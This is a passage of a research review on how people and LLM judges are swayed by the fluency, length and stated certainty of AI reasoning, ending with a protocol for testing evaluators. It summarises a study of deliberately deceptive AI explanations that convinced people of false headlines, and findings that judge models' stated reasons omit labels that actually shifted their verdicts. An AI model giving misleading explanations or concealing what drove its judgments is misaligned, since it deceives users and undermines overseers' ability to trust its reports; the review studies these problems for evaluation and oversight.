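Tone influenced people's confidence in an answer much more when they couldn't easily judge the answer themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model had answered a question correctly. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In one experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers. The explanations came in three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"), each at three lengths.

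People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, for all three models. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors above 100 for these effects, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if certainty had an effect than if it had none. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the stated certainty did not indicate whether the answer was right, though it may outside the experiment.

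The explanations at the three levels of certainty also differed in content. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. The hedged explanation objected that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is a bad argument against the right answer. A reader who lost confidence could have been responding to this objection as well as to the words "not completely sure".

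### What moral judgments show about factual ones

Comparing the two studies helps show which of Park and colleagues' results might apply to factual questions. Most readers can form their own opinion of a moral scenario, which limits how much the model's tone can affect whether they agree with it. Readers who have no idea whether a chemistry answer is right don't have an opinion of their own to rely on. We should therefore expect the verdict to matter less and the text around it to matter more when people judge facts they don't know.

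The difficulty of spotting omissions is more likely to carry over to other subjects, since a reader of any argument has to notice what is missing. Contradictions are also visible in the text whatever its subject. But many of the invented details in Park and colleagues' chains were about the picture in front of the participants, who could check them by looking. An invented fact about a chemical reaction might go unnoticed far more often.

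Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before they rated the verdict, which limits both kinds of generalisation. Someone who reads a model's answer at work usually isn't prompted to look for errors and may check less carefully.

### Longer reasoning

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer text made people more confident. Participants saw either a bare statement of certainty, with a median of 9 words, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115 words. The evidence for an increase in confidence was stronger between no explanation and a short one (a Bayes factor above 100) than between a short explanation and a long one (a Bayes factor of 25).

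Long explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike. Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Unlike an acceptance rate, the AUC stays the same if someone simply becomes more confident in every answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

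The models' own probabilities for their answers were much more informative, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. In a separate experiment with unmodified explanations, people reached AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. They had little knowledge of their own to add, since they chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

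Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found no such effect of length. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and showed them an AI's recommendations with no reasoning, one reason or three reasons. People agreed with the AI more often when they saw reasoning, but three reasons had about the same effect as one.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, the clearest change came from showing some reasoning rather than none. Steyvers and colleagues recorded confidence on a continuous scale, which can reveal shifts too small to change a yes-or-no decision. The hiring managers had also made their own decision before they saw the AI's, which gave them a reason to resist it that people facing an unfamiliar physics question didn't have.

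### Reasoning and knowledge the AI lacks

The hiring experiment mainly tested whether people use what they know when an AI's reasoning supports a different decision. In the first 20 decisions, participants saw each candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit. A formula with some randomness determined who should be hired, and it gave most weight to personality fit. The AI never had the personality score, and Chen and colleagues told participants so before the second half.

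Participants all studied the same ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they first made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. A correct decision earned 7.5 cents, and nobody learned during the experiment which decisions had been correct.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, without the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
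| Final agreement with the AI, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Without the extra score, the increase from 88.7% to 90.7% was statistically significant, while the increase to 90.0% narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). With the extra score, both increases were clearly significant. People relied less on the AI when they knew it lacked information, but its reasoning still led some of them to agree with it again.

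Three reasons reduced the share of final decisions that went against the AI from 11.3% to 9.3% in the first half and from 22.7% to 18.3% in the second, a reduction of nearly a fifth each time. The drop was larger in percentage points in the second half (4.4 against 2.0) because people had more disagreements left to give up. Knowing what the AI lacked made people override it twice as often, but it didn't make them any less responsive to its reasoning.

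Chen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning crowds out human knowledge, because the groups that saw it gained less accuracy from the extra score. But they report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than people working alone. Starting from a higher level makes a later gain smaller even if people use the new information just as well. The gains don't show whether people who saw reasoning made worse final decisions in the second half than people who saw none, which would be the direct test of the conclusion.

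The reasons weren't raw reasoning chains either. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the original reasoning, and a model was then prompted to give three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the writer were still working it out. One reason was that an earlier candidate with better education and the same experience had not been hired. Nothing in the text cast doubt on the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a one-sided argument that resembles a reasoning chain. A real chain, with its doubts and corrections, might persuade them less.

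### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Agreeing with a model more often is harmful only if people accept more wrong answers, and useful if they accept more right ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, reported the two cases separately in an early experiment. In it, 80 people judged whether claims about topics such as the planet Neptune were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check.

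Participants judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help and 74% of the time with an explanation from ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. Their accuracy was 87% when the explanation reached the right verdict and 35% when it reached the wrong one. People who judged the claims ChatGPT got wrong without seeing its explanations were right 49% of the time. Si and colleagues call this over-reliance.

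People followed ChatGPT's wrong explanations too often, but its correct explanations raised agreement more. Each claim was either true or false, so if people were 35% accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they had agreed with it on the other 65%. Without seeing ChatGPT's verdict, they would have reached the same one on 51% of those claims, so the wrong explanations raised agreement by 14 points. On the claims ChatGPT got right, the explanations raised agreement by 26 points from a baseline of 61%.

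With 16 people in each group, the 14-point change has a margin of error of about 17 points by our calculation. The explanations also stated ChatGPT's verdict, so this comparison can't separate the argument's influence from the verdict's.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the answer in view throughout and varied what came with it. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but usually couldn't solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people:

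| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | *d′* (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 |

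Palod and colleagues describe reasoning chains and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and say that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this description of the full reasoning chain. It raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the estimated *d′* was as high as for two-sided arguments. The description fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both kinds of answer, though still more for right ones.

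Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% for the full chain and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. They attribute the 47.3% to participants' lack of knowledge. That is probably right, but it supports showing the reasoning, since it gave people with little knowledge more information to judge by.

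The groups are too small to establish whether the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing the full chain widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by 14.8 points, but the margin of error is about 19 points even if we treat every judgment as independent. The result for the two-sided arguments is similarly uncertain. All four explanations appear to have helped a little, but none of the improvements is clearly distinguishable from chance.

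On problems that participants said they couldn't have solved, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full chain. This is weak evidence against Tu and colleagues' view that checking a chain usually takes more ability than judging the answer.

### Helpful explanations and accurate judgments

People don't necessarily prefer the explanations that help them most. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning chain. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument after the answer was known.

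People who rated a reasoning chain helpful had accepted its answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who rated it unhelpful. We calculate from the other published rates that about 55% of the answers whose chains were rated helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the rest. A right answer was only about 1.2 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a chain rated helpful. If people accepted answers because the chains seemed helpful, they relied far too much on a weak sign of correctness.

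Participants judged the answer before they rated the chain, so some may have called the chain helpful because they had already accepted the answer. An experimenter could test this by collecting helpfulness ratings from people who never judge the answer.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar mismatch. They asked 136 people to use an AI's answers to questions about short texts, along with different explanations. Some explanations highlighted the words that people or an algorithm had picked as most important to the answer, and others were sentences written by people or ChatGPT. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the algorithms' highlights. But people who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to perform worse.

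The AI was wrong half of the time by design, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge, so people needed some distrust to do well. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the most trusting people might score highest. The correlation also shares a weakness with the one between agreement and trust, because both compare people who chose to trust the AI with people who didn't. People gave one kind of algorithmic highlighting the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust and performed best with it, but performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation.

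### Valid and invalid explanations

None of these studies of factual answers separates a good argument from a bad one that reaches the same conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In that study, 1,192 people rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

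Wrong verdicts on news headlines had a large effect even without an explanation. By the paper's regression estimates, they raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict was the same with and without an explanation, so the added text must have caused the extra change.

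Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale could produce this difference even if the deceptive explanations were neither better written nor more persuasive. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one. A fair comparison would use people whose first ratings left equal room to move in both directions.

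To study validity, the researchers checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish its verdict. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation mentioned a nationwide bus tour, which wouldn't show that the event existed even if the tour were real. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). The effect for true headlines wasn't significant, and the estimate (−0.31) suggests that invalid explanations may have made people doubt them slightly more than valid ones did.

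That is limited evidence that people respond to validity. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines may be easier to believe than others. About half of the 28 headlines were false, which leaves perhaps seven in each group. The analysis treats thousands of ratings of these few headlines as independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

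The labels aren't completely reliable either. The paper counts as true a trivia statement that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, as participants read in the supposedly deceptive explanation. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

Another problem would remain even with more headlines. Every valid explanation of why a false headline was true had to contain a falsehood, like the chain that ends in 672, while an invalid one could consist entirely of true statements. Validity and factuality may therefore have varied together, and people may have found the invented facts more convincing because they were more directly relevant. To isolate validity, an experimenter could write two explanations for each false headline, each with an invented fact, but make only one fact sufficient to establish the headline.

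## What makes evaluators depend less on fluency?

A remedy for dependence on fluency can make an evaluator better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can just make the evaluator stricter. Few researchers have tested remedies on fluent and clumsy versions of the same chain. Most of the evidence shows whether evaluators judge more accurately, and only some shows whether wording or padding sways them less.

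### Reasoning before the verdict

Tu and colleagues' judges had to answer in one word. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested letting judges write out their reasoning first, using three small Qwen3 models. The judges chose between two responses, one of which was known to be better, and saw every pair in both orders. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and we averaged its accuracy over the test's four categories.

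| Method | Average accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Grading criteria in the prompt | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 |

One response in each pair was better, so a judge couldn't raise its accuracy by becoming stricter. The gain of more than 10 points therefore reflects an improved ability to tell the better response from the worse one.

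The evidence that reasoning reduced the influence of length is less clear. When the researchers had another model pad out the worse response, the judge scored 73.9 without reasoning and 83.5 with it. But in the hardest category, reasoning raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% even without padding. With padding, the scores in that category were 59.5 and 71.9, so the reasoning judge may have done better only because it was more accurate in general. The paper describes these scores as consistency in one place and accuracy in another, so an exact comparison is impossible.

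Reasoning also can't make up for a model's lack of ability. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 44.5% in the hardest category without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing.

### Structured steps and reference solutions

Letting judges reason freely helped less on competition mathematics. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compared grading methods on human-graded solutions to Putnam and olympiad-level problems. Free reasoning often made the judges' grades less consistent and didn't significantly change their agreement with the human grades. Reasoning in prescribed steps restored consistency and often improved agreement, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

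The most reliable method was a simpler one, in which the judge compared the solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It was among the top three methods for all five models and the best for three. The measure was correlation with human grades, which stays the same if a judge lowers every grade by one point. A higher correlation therefore means the judge ranked the solutions more as people did.

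*Mixture of Graders* argues against relying on one method. Its better evidence is that a small model trained to choose a method based on the problem and its reference solution reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8%. The paper also reports that the best of 13 methods for a given problem differed from the best overall method in 76% of cases. This is weak evidence, because the figure would be about 92% (12 in 13) if all the methods were equally good and differed only by chance.

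Even with a reference, judges tend to be generous towards flawed proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that otherwise read like the originals. Experts graded them from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large differences most. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

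The researchers then tried a more elaborate method. A model first argues for each possible grade and then rates how fair those grades are, returning more often to the promising ones. They compared this with a majority vote of 16 separate attempts. The average error shows how generous a judge is, and we calculated how widely its errors spread around that average, using

spread² = (root mean squared error)² − (average error)².

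| Judge | Agreement (QWK), vote → new method | Average error | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 → 0.66 | −0.62 → −0.60 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 → 0.35 | +2.15 → +0.20 | 2.2 → 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 → 0.63 | +1.38 → +0.34 | 2.1 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 → 0.57 | +1.81 → −0.98 | 2.4 → 1.9 |

Kimi's grades improved because it stopped scoring solutions two points too high, although its errors otherwise became more scattered. Qwen3.5-27B also became stricter, but its errors became less scattered, so part of its improvement probably came from grading individual solutions better.

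Training on solutions with planted errors had an even more one-sided effect when the judge had no reference. It corrected the average grade, but the model could still hardly tell better solutions from worse ones. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B graded such solutions 3.4 points too low on average. Afterwards it graded them only 0.2 points too high, but QWK rose from −0.11 to just 0.06.

Some remedies are meant only to make judges stricter. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a jury of three models that takes the lowest of their grades when they agree within one point, because LLM judges tend to be too generous. This is reasonable if the judges are known to be generous, but it also lowers the grades of sound solutions. The same project found that small wording flaws in a marking scheme often misled the judges, so marking schemes need testing too.

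### When solving the problem first helps

*Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that makes the judge solve the problem and use its own solution as the reference. This gives the judge evidence about the final answer that doesn't depend on the prose. The method fails if the judge can't solve the problem or makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. Stephan and colleagues found that harder problems were also harder to judge.

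Comparing the final answer with the judge's own doesn't help check an argument that reaches the right answer, because the two match whether or not the steps are sound. A match can also do harm if the judge takes it as a reason to stop reading. In one case from Sun and colleagues, a judge solved the problem from scratch, confirmed the answer and gave full marks without examining the order of the student's steps, which had been scrambled.

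A prompt for checking steps should therefore give different instructions. One in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the judge not to solve the problem again, except for trivial local derivations. Instead, the judge checks whether each algebraic step is valid, whether a theorem's conditions hold and whether the conclusion fits the steps. But the prompt also supplies the expected answer, which could reassure the judge just as its own answer could. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* has the judge find the earliest flawed step even if the answer is correct. This gives the judge something specific to look for, and a person can quickly check the step it identifies.

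Checking every step doesn't reliably separate shortcuts from intended solutions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) applied a step checker to 109 solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut and 117 that solved the problem as intended. The checker flagged 85% of the shortcuts, but also 53% of the intended solutions, for small slips. A shortcut can also have no faulty step. For example, a solver may find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. A team has to decide whether using such a shortcut counts as a flaw before it can say whether the checker was wrong.

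### Stronger judges

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined the effect of replacing a judge with a newer or larger one. Qwen3-1.7B was the weakest judge on LLMBar, the instruction-following test. Reversing the order of the responses changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 12% to 15% for four versions of the stronger MiniMax M2. Verbosity bias, measured by adding a harmless, generic passage to a response, was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

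Across eight judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with how often a judge reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. This follows partly from the definitions, because a judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. If it does so for 32% of pairs, its average accuracy can't exceed 84%. The padding test is better evidence that stronger judges respond less to surface features, although the audit doesn't show which difference between the models was responsible.

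Upgrading the model doesn't reliably produce this improvement. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the two families, only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. On another dataset, PandaLM, the 32B model scored lower than the 1.7B model (76.9% versus 77.9%).

Asking one judge several times helps little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between a judge's repeated errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on LLMBar. By a standard formula for correlated samples, five verdicts with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Combining different models didn't make the errors independent either.

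Strong judges also differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Claude flagged 25.8% of 300 solutions for shortcuts, Gemini flagged 26.4% of the same set, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. GPT-5.2 used rules meant to tighten the definition of a shortcut as grounds for flagging more solutions. All the judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

### Do a judge's reasons reveal what moved it?

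A team could discard a verdict if the judge's explanation showed that polish had influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether judges' explanations reveal what influenced their verdicts. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers or short stories, with false labels stating who had written each text and when.

In one set of 100 pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels "human expert" and "unknown source" shifted its choices by 18 points. Some of the smaller effects, of 3 to 5 points, could be due to chance, but the 30-point shift from swapping dates could not.

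None of the explanations mentioned a label, across about 3,400 verdicts by our count. The models instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. So an explanation that cites only good reasons is not evidence that bad ones had no effect on the verdict.

The test format made honest explanations less likely. The judges had to name the better response before giving a brief reason, so the reason couldn't have guided the choice. The prompt also asked why the response was better, which made judges less likely to cite a date, since a date isn't a quality of the text. A judge that writes its reasoning first might mention the label more often.

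Tapwal and colleagues tried to make a judge's verdict depend on its written reasons, using a method called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict. The researchers compared this method with a direct verdict and with a prompt that only named the four criteria. The table gives the shift towards a summary after they padded it or made it sound more confident, as a range across five small judges.

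| Method | Shift towards padded text | Shift towards confident text | Ties on near-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | about 0% |
| Named criteria | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 71–84% |
| Fixed notes first | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 82–94% |

Naming the criteria made the judges more susceptible than giving no criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. However, the prompt they print has judges give the verdict before the explanation, so this condition may not have tested reasoning before the verdict.

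Fixed notes nearly eliminated padding's effect on verdicts. Many of those verdicts were ties, and a judge that always declares a tie would resist padding completely but couldn't choose the better text. Ties can't be the whole explanation, since judges with named criteria also declared many and padding still shifted their verdicts. But the main tests compared paraphrases of the same summary, which a good judge should call equal, so they don't show whether judges with fixed notes can still pick the better text. To test that, the researchers would have to pad the worse of two summaries that differ in quality. They also report no confidence intervals.

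### Clearer reasoning for people

For people, the equivalent of a structured prompt is reasoning that is easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Users could click on a premise to see where it came from, and comment on a faulty step to have the model redo the rest. The solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones.

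In the experiment, 80 people each checked four solutions to GSM8K problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw the new format and the other saw ordinary reasoning chains.

| | New format | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, but those in trust and accuracy weren't. The change in accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the format may have improved accuracy by up to 5 points or reduced it by as much as 17.

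The new format may have made people less likely to notice wrong answers. Schröppel measured successful corrections only among people who had recognised at least one wrong answer. That group included 13 of the 37 people (35%) who used the new format and 24 of the 43 (56%) who used the ordinary chains, a difference barely within the margin of error. If the difference is real, people found the clearer format easier to use but caught fewer mistakes with it. However, the two groups saw different solutions, so the errors in the new format may have been harder to find.

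### Evidence beside the explanation

People can also check a conclusion against its sources rather than the model's argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, while others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. The experiment appears as a chapter in Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also presents the method for generating the uncertainty explanations.

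Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents.

These results show what people used and valued, but the experiment can't show how much the documents improved accuracy because they were available in every condition. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so it was easy to be cautious. A direct test would withhold the documents from some participants and compare how many right and wrong verdicts each group accepted.

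### A protocol for a small evaluation team

The following protocol combines controls and remedies from these studies, but no experiment has tested the full combination.

1. **Define the errors.** Decide whether a skipped step, a shuffled order or a shortcut counts as a flaw, and include an example of each in the instructions, which Sun and colleagues didn't do for missing steps.

2. **Build a test set with mismatched cases.** Take 50 problems of the kind the team normally evaluates and write four chains for each: sound steps with a right answer, flawed steps with a right answer, valid steps with a wrong answer, and flawed steps with a wrong answer. For the third kind, use a false premise in half the chains and change only the answer line in the others. Then write each chain in fluent and clumsy wording, without adding hedges or changing the order. This gives 400 chains. Two people should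 confirm that both versions contain the same steps, errors and answer.

3. **Ask for the verdict on the answer twice.** In one session, give the evaluator only the question and answer. In a separate session, add the chain. Ask for a probability that the answer is right, and have LLM judges solve the problem first both times. Repeat some of the answer-only sessions to see how often verdicts change by chance. With human evaluators, use different groups so that nobody judges the same problem twice.

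4. **Ask for the verdict on the steps separately.** Remove the answer line, without putting filler in its place, and tell the evaluator not to solve the problem again. It should quote the first step that doesn't follow or contains a false statement, or report that there is none, before it gives a verdict. The last calculation may still contain the answer.

5. **Calculate sensitivity and criterion for each wording.** Count a probability above 50% as acceptance. The table shows three prompts for the same judge, with invented figures for the condition in which it sees the chain.

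| Prompt (all figures invented) | Fluent: right / wrong answers accepted | Clumsy: right / wrong answers accepted | *d′*, fluent / clumsy | *c*, fluent / clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% / 50% | 55% / 20% | 1.04 / 0.97 | −0.52 / 0.36 |
| "Be strict" | 70% / 32% | 37% / 10% | 0.99 / 0.95 | −0.03 / 0.81 |
| "Solve the problem first" | 85% / 20% | 82% / 18% | 1.88 / 1.83 | −0.10 / 0.00 |

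The strict prompt reduces the share of fluent wrong answers accepted from 50% to 32%, but it doesn't improve *d′*, and the gap in *c* between fluent and clumsy chains is still more than 0.8. Solving the problem first raises *d′* and nearly closes the gap. The same calculation works for the verdict on the steps, using only chains with right answers and counting sound and flawed chains instead of right and wrong answers. The margin of error is up to 10 points for each of the rates for the answers and up to 14 for each of the rates for the steps, so a test set of this size will detect only large effects.

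6. **Choose which real outputs a person should read.** Send on any output for which the verdict on the answer changes when the evaluator sees the chain, and any for which it accepts the answer but flags a step. Also send a random sample of the rest, because an evaluator can make the same mistake in every session.

7. **Record enough to repeat the test.** Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many responses the software could read, what it did with the others, and how verdicts changed after reversing the order or adding padding. Keep the raw outputs too. Run the test again whenever the judge changes, and add new chains when the model being judged changes, since its wrong answers may read differently from the old ones.
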